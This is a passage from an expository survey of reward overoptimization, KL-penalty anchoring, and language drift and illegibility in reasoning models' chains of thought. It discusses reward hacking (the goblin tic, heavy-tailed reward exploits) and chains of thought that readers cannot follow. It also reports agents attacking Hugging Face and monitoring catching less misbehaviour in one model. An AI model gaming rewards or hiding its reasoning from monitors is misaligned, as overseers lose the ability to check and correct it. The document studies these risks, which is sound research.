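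Overoptimization can also happen with ordinary text. In another test, the researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from the imitation-trained model and kept the one with the highest score. Every summary was an ordinary sample from a fluent model, and even the strictest selection produced a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats from that model. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked early and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and stricter selection after that made the summaries worse. ROUGE matched human preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from imitation-trained models, but in only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, for summaries from the policy trained on human feedback.

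### Goblins in ChatGPT

Gibberish like that produced by Ziegler and colleagues is easy to notice, but a habit that a reward favors only slightly can pass through several generations of a commercial model before anyone traces its source. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users found GPT-5.1 oddly familiar after its launch in November 2025. When the company looked into the model's verbal tics, it found that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, with the creatures appearing in metaphors. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

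The increase became more noticeable after GPT-5.4. The company found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. This setting produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other replies.

Engineers then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards for creature metaphors.

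The habit also spread to replies where that reward had never applied. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. If the word went from one reply in 100 to one in 50 with the instructions, and from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000 without them, its log-odds would rise by about 0.7 in both cases. We would expect this from coupling, where rewarding a word in one setting raises its probability in all of them.

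The evidence is a comparison from the company's own audit, not an experiment. Engineers did not report a training run that was identical except for the missing reward. The comparison also does not show whether the reward favored the word "goblin" itself or a playful style that tended to include it. Replacing "goblin" with another noun in the same sentences and scoring them again would distinguish these possibilities.

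Goblins and "These These These" both come from a reward that overrates some feature of the text. But a reply that mentions a goblin is grammatical, makes sense and may well answer the question, so a fluency score from a language model would barely penalize it. Each goblin looks harmless, and OpenAI writes that a single one could even be charming. The problem is that goblins appear too often, which no one can judge from one reply.

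The change is also tiny in terms of KL divergence. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 contained the word before training and the rate rose by 175%, to 2.75 in 1,000. Counting only whether the word appears, the divergence is about 0.001 nats per reply, thousands of times less than the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed, so a penalty on total divergence would barely discourage the change. The starting point also differed, because goblins were unusual in such replies but not extremely improbable. The policy would have produced some from the beginning, and the reward could reinforce them directly.

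The habit continued without the Nerdy personality that had encouraged it. Engineers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate, and OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded outputs contain the tic, the tic becomes more common, and the next model learns it from those outputs. A search of the imitation data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention them. Keeping such a model close to its own imitation-trained version would not have removed the goblins, because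 that version had already learned to mention them.

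## The KL penalty and other anchors

Ziegler's team kept their policy writing ordinary sentences by charging it for every departure from the reference model. With this KL penalty, training no longer maximizes the average reward alone. It maximizes

J(π) = (average of r(x) over the policy's outputs) − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, r(x) is the reward for output x, and β sets the size of the charge. Some papers write the weight as 1/β, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) do in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, so in their notation a large β means a weak penalty.

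The policy that maximizes J gives each output its reference probability times exp(r(x)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the average of exp(r(x)/β) over the reference model's outputs. Substituting this formula into the definition of KL divergence turns the objective into

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when the policy equals π*, so no other policy can score as high.

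### A price for leaving the prior

Korbak and colleagues base their Bayesian interpretation on this formula. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Here the outputs are the hypotheses, and exp(r(x)/β) takes the place of the likelihood.

One can also sample exactly from π* by drawing outputs from the pretrained model and keeping each one with probability exp(−gap/β), where the gap is how far its reward falls short of the highest reward any output can get.

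Suppose again that an output starts with a probability of one in a million, and that its reward is 1 higher than every other output's. With β = 0.1, the procedure keeps one in 22,026 of the other outputs. A million draws would leave, on average, one copy of the rare output and about 45 other outputs, so the best policy produces the rare output 2.2% of the time. With β = 0.05, the procedure keeps only one in 485 million of the others, and the rare output's share rises to 99.8%.

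The KL penalty discourages the policy from leaving the prior but doesn't prevent it. Making a one-in-a-million output almost certain moves the policy about 13.8 nats from the prior. If that output has a reward advantage of 1, the penalty outweighs the advantage at β = 0.1, where it is 1.38, but not at β = 0.05, where it is 0.69. Each tenfold cut in prior probability adds only 2.3β to the penalty, so an output that starts at one in ten trillion would still take over once β fell below about 0.033.

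As β approaches zero, the procedure keeps only the best-scoring outputs, which is the collapse that Korbak's team describe for training without a penalty. They consider the objection that a translator or summarizer needs only the best output. They reply that a full distribution lets people measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most probable output is often poor.

Under this formula, two outputs that earn the same reward have equal exponential factors, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as under the prior, however small β is. An anchored bargaining agent that earns the same points with "I would like the two books" and "two books me" should therefore prefer the first as strongly as it did at the start.

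When a change in wording raises the reward, the penalty limits the change but doesn't prevent it. In the reply with ten places for an article, the pretrained model leaves each place empty 5% of the time. Suppose every omission adds 0.1 to the reward. At β = 0.05, the log-odds of omission rise by 2 at each place, and the best policy drops 28% of its articles. Dropping all ten would give an advantage of 1, the same as the rare output in the earlier example, but the policy almost never does so. The result is a mild but widespread loss of grammar.

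### The pull during a run

In the idealized update, with a step size of 0.1, an output with a reward advantage of 1 gains 0.1 in log-odds at every update. With a penalty, the gain per update is

0.1 · (1 − β · s)

where s is the log-odds that the output has gained since the start of training. The pull toward the reference model grows with the distance covered, like the pull of a spring, and it cancels the push from the reward when s reaches 1/β. At β = 0.1 the total gain can't exceed 10. After 138 updates, when the unanchored policy produces the one-in-a-million output half the time, the anchored policy produces it 0.18% of the time, and its share never passes 2.2% however long the run lasts.

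The KL penalty's pull is also weak when the policy is close to the pretrained model. If a change in wording doesn't affect the reward, the pull back is β times the displacement, so with a small β the side effects of other updates can outweigh it for a long time. The optimal policy would have the old wording, but a real run may end well before reaching it.

Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced the method to language modeling. According to Korbak's team, Jaques's group called it "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017 and "KL-control" in 2019. Ziegler and colleagues describe the 2017 work as using rewards based on music theory and the 2019 work as learning from implicit human preferences in dialogue. Both used versions of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action instead of adjusting probabilities directly. Ziegler's team applied the penalty to PPO and to large pretrained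 models by subtracting β · ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) from the reward of each sampled output.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" gives three purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty rewards variety, and it keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks it was also part of the task, because the people who compared continuations judged only style, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

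With a fixed β, runs with different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model. For some experiments the team therefore chose a target KL divergence and had a controller adjust β after each step, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close. The controller could change β by at most 2% per step, so doubling it took at least 35 steps. With a target of 10 nats, a policy could produce the one-in-a-million output about 76% of the time if all of its divergence came from making that output more likely.

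### Human text and moving references

An anchor can also act on text that the policy didn't write. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI combined the KL penalty with continued next-token prediction on pretraining text, because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on public tests of skills such as reading comprehension and translation. The combined objective adds

γ · (average of ln π(text) over human-written text)

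where γ is a weight. The supervised self-play in the translation game works in the same way, with human translations as the text.

Mixing human text into training raises that text's probability under the policy, which lowers KL(human text‖policy). This divergence is only 0.69 nats for a policy that writes gibberish half the time and otherwise matches human text. The KL penalty uses KL(policy‖pretrained model), which is about 34 nats for the same policy if the pretrained model would produce that gibberish once in 10^30 tries. Mixing in human text therefore does little to discourage gibberish directly, but it covers a wider range of subjects than the penalty does. The penalty applies only to the policy's outputs on the training prompts, so the policy could lose a skill in a subject those prompts never raise without any change in its penalty.

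Some methods keep the KL penalty but update the reference model during training. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) train reasoning models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens and penalize divergence from a reference that changes during the run. They describe this as standard practice in policy-gradient methods.

Such a penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it goes. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million output, which has an advantage of 1, settles at a probability of 2.2%. If the trainer then makes this policy the new reference, the output's log-odds can rise by another 10, which brings its probability to 99.8%. Two rounds at β = 0.1 therefore give the same result as a fixed reference with β = 0.05. In general, k rounds divide the effective β by k, so a long run with frequent refreshes approaches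 training with no anchor. Even at β = 1, where a fixed reference would hold the output below three in a million, 14 rounds raise its probability above 50%.

### Penalties and early stopping

Ending the run sooner also limits a policy's distance from the pretrained model. In the idealized update, early stopping and a KL penalty give identical results. For example, a hundred updates with a step size of 0.1 multiply each output's starting probability by exp(10 · r(x)), and so does a penalty with β = 0.1.

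In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested whether this holds for real policies. They needed far more judgments than people could supply, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs with this model and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

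As a policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: score = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: score = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the proxy model. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero, the starting policy's score, at e times that distance. By this formula, a policy has lost everything it gained when its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, then confirmed its prediction at 10 nats, with as many as 60,000 samples per prompt.

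They then trained policies with different KL penalties. At any given distance from the initial policy, the penalized policies scored higher on the proxy model but the same on the gold model. A stronger penalty made the run settle earlier along the same curve of gold score against distance, so its effect resembled early stopping. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

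They add that the result may be particularly sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm. PPO also keeps each policy close to a recent one, which slows its departure from the initial policy. This indirect constraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers don't know why. The judge was itself a reward model and would probably fail to detect some of the strange text that a person would reject, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary overoptimization than about gibberish.

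In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though the policy may need more steps to reach that distance. He cites no experiment for this, and the result from Gao et al. contradicts it in the one setting they tested.

Without a penalty, the KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Updates in random directions would make it grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the quadratic growth suggests that successive updates pushed in much the same direction. Best-of-n sampling stays near the original model, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Gao's team conclude that one shouldn't use KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. A policy can move far in directions unrelated to the reward, and a small change toward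 higher reward can alter its behavior substantially.

The same curve appears outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to results from methods that train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. The paper measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers over human ones. Gao's formula had half the error of a quadratic curve.

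Part of the shape follows from the formula for π*. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the penalized optimum raises their mean by σ²/β, at a divergence K of σ²/(2β²). The gain therefore equals σ · √(2K) and grows with the square root of the divergence. Others had observed this square-root pattern in training, and Korbak et al. had listed it among the facts their Bayesian account didn't yet explain. The calculation covers only the proxy score, and the true score falls behind because the proxy is imperfect.

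How soon it falls behind depends on how much human judgment went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the outputs as independent draws from a bell curve, with M comparisons between them, and prove that no method can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed divergence, and p is the fraction of all outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. Divergence beyond the logarithm brings no improvement that the comparisons can support. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 13 nats if p = 1 and 6.4 nats if only one output in 1,000 is relevant to each prompt. Ten times as many comparisons raise the limit by only 2.3 nats. By this formula, the summarization policy that ended 250 nats from its reference model would have needed more than 10^100 comparisons.

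Aouad's team tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The team optimized by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting samples from the reference model, not by reinforcement learning. An RL policy also uses part of its KL allowance on changes unrelated to the reward, so it probably gains less for the same K.

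### Errors with heavy tails

A small KL divergence does not always mean a small change in reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward into the true quality of an output and an error, and shows that whether a tight penalty guarantees good results depends on how often extreme errors occur. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential.

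Suppose that under the pretrained model the probability of a reward error above t is 1/t³. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion samples. A policy that produces them 0.1% of the time and is otherwise unchanged raises its average reward by at least 10, at a divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the gain is again at least 10 and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence, while behaving exactly as before on nearly all prompts. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

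An exponential tail prevents this. If the probability of an error above t is e^−t, producing errors above 10,000 in 0.1% of outputs requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats for the same gain of 10, and a higher threshold doesn't reduce the divergence needed. Kwa's team prove that with such a tail, any bounded divergence allows only a bounded gain. If the error is also independent of the true quality, and the true quality has a light tail and no upper limit, then weakening the penalty improves the true quality without limit.

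The negative result requires heavy tails but not independence, while the reassuring one requires both light tails and independence. Kwa and colleagues believe that real reward errors are not independent. They also stress that the policies in the first proof are only some of the many with high reward, so whether training finds them depends on how the run goes.

They then examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Scores for text written by the chat model Llama 2 roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time would gain 0.026 in average reward but add 13 nats of KL divergence, because the string's log-probability under Llama 2 was about −1,340. The KL penalty would have worked well in this test because the exploitable errors were small and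 extremely improbable.

Replies to this result have looked for other penalties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace KL divergence with Rényi divergence. The version of order 2 is

D₂(P‖Q) = ln( Σ P(x)² / Q(x) )

Squaring P before dividing by Q gives rare outputs much more weight. In the example with the 1/t³ tail, the policy that exploits errors above 10,000 is 13.8 nats from the prior by this measure, and the one that exploits errors above a million is 18.4 nats away. This distance grows as the exploit becomes more extreme, whereas the KL divergence fell to nearly zero.

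Zhang's team prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the reward finite when the tail falls like exp(−t^a) for any a > 0. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks that searched for high-scoring tokens, higher-order Rényi divergences reduced extreme scores and kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did. They should also make it harder for a policy to learn a good answer that the pretrained model would almost never give. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves performance guarantees for light-tailed noise and lists heavy-tailed errors as an open problem.

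An anchor can also fail because the base policy it is tied to allows unwanted actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) considers a base policy that learned by imitating a trusted demonstrator. In an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated imitator is uncertain what the demonstrator would do, so it gives some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. A KL limit then leaves room for those actions. In the paper's formal setting, the limit must be fairly tight to stop the policy from earning almost the maximum reward, and this requirement loosens only extremely slowly as demonstrations are added. For language models, this means that the pretrained model's probabilities are least informative for text far from anything in the training data.

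### Reasoning models without the penalty

Researchers moved away from the KL penalty as rewards changed from learned scores to checked answers. Lambert reports that projects in 2025 dropped it. The theory gives some support to that choice, because a reward of 0 or 1 has no tail, so the exploit in *Catastrophic Goodhart* can't occur.

The KL penalty probably also constrains the policy more when the text is longer. The reference model incurs no penalty, so the best penalized policy can't have a penalty larger than the reward it gains. With rewards between 0 and 1, its divergence is at most 1/β. At β = 0.01 that allows 100 nats, which is a loose limit for a continuation of 24 tokens. Spread over a chain of thought of 5,000 tokens, it is 0.02 nats per token, about a twentieth of what Ziegler's team allowed in the sentiment task. Engineers who want the policy to change how it reasons would have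 to make β very small or drop the term. Some implementations average the divergence over tokens instead of summing it, which loosens the limit in proportion to the length.

The outcome of such runs is less clear. Huang and colleagues trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with GRPO, two of its variants, GRPO with a KL penalty, and GRPO with a related penalty based on Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. In every recipe, with or without a penalty, accuracy rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. This seems to be the closest that published work on reasoning models comes to an ablation of the KL penalty.

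They also prove that a fixed penalty can't prevent this in general. If one way of solving a problem gets more reward than the next best, and the difference divided by β is large enough, the penalized optimum puts nearly all its probability on that one way. For example, if two methods start out equally likely and succeed 90% and 80% of the time, the better one ends up with 73% of the probability at β = 0.1 and 99.995% at β = 0.01. A JS penalty is weaker still, because JS divergence never exceeds ln 2, so the penalty for leaving the reference model is at most 0.69 · β.

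As a remedy, Huang's team propose prompting the policy with several solution methods for each question during training, and adding a term that stops any one method from growing much faster than the others. Neither step refers to the pretrained model. Accuracy improved by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi. The team measured accuracy and the variety of methods but not the quality of the language, which could degrade even if the policy kept several methods.

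The reward seems to matter more than the missing KL penalty in the experiments in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on programming problems, and no run used the penalty. One run used GRPO with rewards from test cases. The others rewarded the model for confidence in its own text, such as low uncertainty about each next token.

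With test cases, the model's answers were still about 5,300 tokens long after 100 steps, and its accuracy on new problems had improved. Under the confidence rewards, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049. The rate of repetition rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030, compared with 0.002 in the run with test cases. Accuracy improved at first under these rewards and then stalled or fell. A confidence reward directly encourages the policy to narrow its distribution, so the policy collapses quickly without an anchor. A run of 100 steps is too short to show that a checked reward is safe without an anchor, but it does show that dropping the penalty doesn't cause immediate damage.

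### Whether anchoring costs reward

Korbak and colleagues write that staying close to the reference model almost always means giving up some reward. This is true almost by definition for the training score, and in Ziegler's sentiment runs the policies with more freedom did score higher. But the reward given up isn't necessarily worth having. In Gao's experiments, once the gold model's score had peaked, further gains in the training score came with a decline in the gold score. In the translation game, constraints on the English raised the score for the German.

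The best evidence that anchoring can hurt training comes from a task in which the pretrained model's usual behavior was wrong. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch to add numbers step by step on a written scratchpad. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add longer numbers, with a reward of 1 for a correct sum. Success depended almost entirely on a few tokens at which the model had to process a digit position it had never seen. The model tended to treat the number as if it were shorter, and it never recovered after making that mistake.

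With the standard penalty, the model often began to get these tokens right and then slid back toward its initial probabilities. The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty at each token by the pretrained model's certainty, raised to a chosen power. Certainty ranges from 0, when probability is spread evenly over all tokens, to 1, when the model is completely confident. With a power of 10, a certainty of 0.7 leaves about 3% of the penalty. A model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits learned eight-digit addition much better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. Despite its title, the paper mainly compares these two forms of the penalty, so it shows that a uniform penalty hurt learning but not that removing the penalty would have worked best.

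Vassoyan's team tested this only on arithmetic, with an 85-million-parameter model. The idea is attractive for ordinary prose because pretrained models tend to be confident about articles, word endings and punctuation, and less confident about what to say next. A penalty weighted this way would therefore preserve grammar while leaving the policy freer to change its reasoning.

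## Drift in reasoning text that the reward does not read

In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), a program checks only the final answer, so strange wording in the chain of thought can't raise or lower the reward directly. For a prompt x with the correct answer y, the policy's expected reward is

reward = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every chain of thought z that the policy could write. A chain matters only through the second factor, the probability that the policy gives the right answer after writing it. Suppose a solution in plain English leads to the right answer 60% of the time, and so does a clipped shorthand that no person could follow. Both earn 0.6 on average, so the updates favor neither. If the shorthand succeeds 62% of the time, the updates favor the shorthand.

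Only the policy itself reads the chain of thought, which it must use to reach the answer. In the translation game, the receiver learned to cope with the sender's odd English, and one sender-receiver pair came to use "punk" for "child". A reasoning model writes and reads its chain with the same weights, so a private meaning could develop without a second network having to learn it. The reward does not push that meaning back toward ordinary usage, and many recent recipes have no KL penalty that would.

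### English and Chinese in one chain of thought

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good test case because RLVR was the only training it received after pretraining, without the usual imitation stage. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained it on mathematics, coding and logic problems for 10,400 updates. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain. The paper doesn't report how often either happened.

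The run included a KL penalty, but its weight was only 0.001, and the engineers replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. Under idealized assumptions, 26 such periods are equivalent to a KL penalty with a fixed reference and a weight of about 0.00004.

Some changes in wording were harmless. For example, the word "wait" was nearly absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after update 8,000, although the reward had no term for it.

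For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the engineers first had the pretrained model imitate several thousand examples of conversational reasoning. They then added a language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the policy writes 2,000 words, of which 40 are Chinese. The language reward is then 0.98 instead of 1, so switching languages increases the expected total reward only if those 40 words raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 2 percentage points. The formula counts words without checking whether they make sense, so meaningless English would earn the full language reward.

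The engineers tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The reward kept the model's language stable, whereas without it the language became steadily less consistent during training. With the reward, mathematics scores were comparable and coding scores were slightly worse. Sullivan and Koller cite this result as evidence that constraining a model's language harms its performance, but the evidence is weak because the loss was slight and appeared on only one of two benchmarks in one small model.

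Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, tried to find which training stage causes language mixing. They gave models 500 math problems in Chinese and counted how often the answers switched between Chinese and English.

| Model | Latest training stage | Answers with a switch | Switches per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.98 |
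| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 7.22 |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 6.20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with language reward | 27.1% | 4.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR is the critical stage. The Qwen figures support this, but the DeepSeek figures fit badly, because R1-Zero, which had no language reward, switched languages less than R1, which had one. The researchers suggest that always taking the most probable next token may explain the conflict with DeepSeek's account, since it hides switches that a policy makes only occasionally. With English prompts, no RLVR model switched in more than 0.6% of answers.

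Better evidence comes from checkpoints of a small open model saved during training. Switching increased as reinforcement learning went on, and among answers to the same question, those with switches tended to earn more reward. By the Price equation, a trait associated with higher reward should become more common.

Mixing languages can save tokens. The English word "undefined" takes one token in these models, while two Chinese equivalents take two each. It is less clear whether switching improves the reasoning. When Li's team blocked all English tokens, QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. Part of that loss may have come from disrupting the model's learned habits, since the block stops it from writing stock English phrases such as the heading "Final Answer". On questions from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction raised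 accuracy. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that denser switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

### Illegible passages, and who can check them

A reader who knows both languages can follow a mixed chain of thought, but other passages seem to make no sense to anyone. According to Sullivan and Koller, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (A. Jose, 2025) reported nonsensical text within otherwise valid reasoning from frontier models, and performance fell considerably without the illegible parts. Sullivan and Koller infer that the models could use text that people could not read.

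Some of this evidence did not hold up. R1's weights are public, but many people run it through hosting companies, and Jose had used one called Targon. In the LessWrong post *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with another host, Novita. Both tests used 100 graduate-level science questions, with three answers to each, and GPT-4o rated how illegible each chain of thought was.

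| Host | Average illegibility | Chains rated 7 or higher | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (original test) | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Novita (second test) | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5. On the questions where Targon's chains were worst, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. The most likely explanation is that Targon set up the model badly, not that R1 learned to write this gibberish in training. Jose replied that he found the argument convincing and that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. He added that GPT-4o had also given high scores to some reasoning that was readable but hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller cite the original finding without this correction.

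Jose still thinks that the models got some use out of the illegible text. In another test, he had sampled 100 answers to each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between how legible a chain was and whether its answer was correct. The two writers agree that a garbled passage might help more than stopping there but less than clear reasoning. A drop in performance when the passage is missing therefore doesn't show whether it was as useful as clear reasoning.

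Outsiders could find the fault in the R1 test because the weights are public, but they can't do the same for OpenAI's models, whose raw reasoning the company does not publish. Sullivan and Koller reprint a passage of GPT-5's reasoning that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its tests. It consists of stray quotation marks and fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by an ordinary line about the final steps of the code. One passage doesn't show how common such text is, and readers can't tell whether it came from training or from a technical fault. The same limit applies to a 2026 paper by Panfilov and colleagues, also cited by Sullivan and Koller, which found illegible text in reasoning extracted from proprietary models.

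The largest known inspection of OpenAI's reasoning text, however, suggests that the text was mostly readable. METR examined about 1,300 raw transcripts when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Eadicicco (2026), in *What happens if AI agents start speaking their own language?*, reports that the transcripts were key to the investigation, so most of them must have been readable. Chris Painter, who helps lead METR, told her he worried that reasoning might one day become unintelligible.

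OpenAI has reported that its monitoring is less likely to catch misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra than in older models. According to Eadicicco, the company also found that Astra can do more tasks without written reasoning and has more control over what it writes. Neither change requires strange wording, since a chain of thought in good English can still omit what the model did.

### Sullivan and Koller's theorems

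Sullivan and Koller offer the most direct argument that RLVR causes drift, which they again measure as the KL divergence from human language to the policy. They compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written solutions. They represent an RLVR run as a sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls, and a fine-tuning run as a sequence of models that never get worse at predicting the solutions. They assume that human language and all the models give every possible text a nonzero probability.

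They prove that drift in RLVR has no upper limit. For any starting model, task and amount of drift, some run drifts further. They do this by mixing the starting model with a policy that writes the chain of thought least probable in human language and then answers correctly. As that policy's share grows, the reward doesn't fall, but ordinary text becomes less probable. At a share of 99.9%, drift is about ln(1,000), or 6.9 nats, higher than at the start.

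The proof shows only that the reward allows such a policy. In the proof, a "run" can consist of just two policies, the starting model and the end result. Real training would almost never sample the least probable chain of thought in human language. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR permits drift but doesn't cause it by itself.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit on drift. The training solutions don't change during the run, so a model that gave them almost no probability would predict them badly. But the limit can be extremely high, because it grows with the largest ratio, over all texts, between the probability in human language and the probability in the training data. If every token of some 256-token text is 10% more probable in human language than in the training data, that ratio is about 40 billion. The theorem therefore doesn't show that supervised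 fine-tuning produces less drift in practice, and they accept that a particular fine-tuning run may drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

Their most ambitious result is that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward. The policy with the highest possible reward gives the most likely correct answer every time and never a wrong one. Human language includes wrong answers, so by their formula this policy's drift is infinite. Any policy with finite drift earns less reward and could earn more by moving closer to this policy. They conclude that developers can't prevent drift without giving up some reward, and that making chains of thought easier to monitor may therefore reduce performance.

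A policy can satisfy this theorem without writing a single strange sentence. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy writes just as they do but makes mistakes less often, without changing the relative probabilities of the correct solutions. If it errs 1% of the time, its drift is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats

If the model errs once in a million attempts, its drift is about 1.06 nats, and this grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though a person could follow every solution it wrote.

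Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection, writing that growing confidence in the answer alone still counts as drift. If people usually fail at a task, a policy that keeps their reasoning and changes only the answers will write mistaken steps followed by correct results, so its words no longer mean what they did. Their argument overlooks a policy that writes correct steps in ordinary words. Suppose one person in a million can solve a problem, and the policy solves it 99% of the time with clear explanations. Its drift is 4.6 nats, far above the 0.69 of a policy that writes gibberish half the time. The theorem is true of the formula, but the formula measures novelty as well as unreadability, so the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce reward.

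### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

The theorems do not establish how much drift occurs in practice, so Sullivan and Koller add a hypothesis. If the pretrained model can already solve a task, reinforcement learning can raise the probability of reasoning it already produces. They call this behavior sharpening and expect little drift from it. If the task is new, the model has to find new behavior, and they expect unusual language to arise as a side effect.

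They tested the idea on three pretrained models with no further training: Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3.2, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. They trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems with written solutions, in two ways, by imitating the solutions and by RLVR with a variant of GRPO. They used five random seeds for each model and method, 30 runs in total.

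| Model | Accuracy before training: first answer, last answer | After RLVR | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 6%, 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma | 2%, 1% | 12% | 24% |
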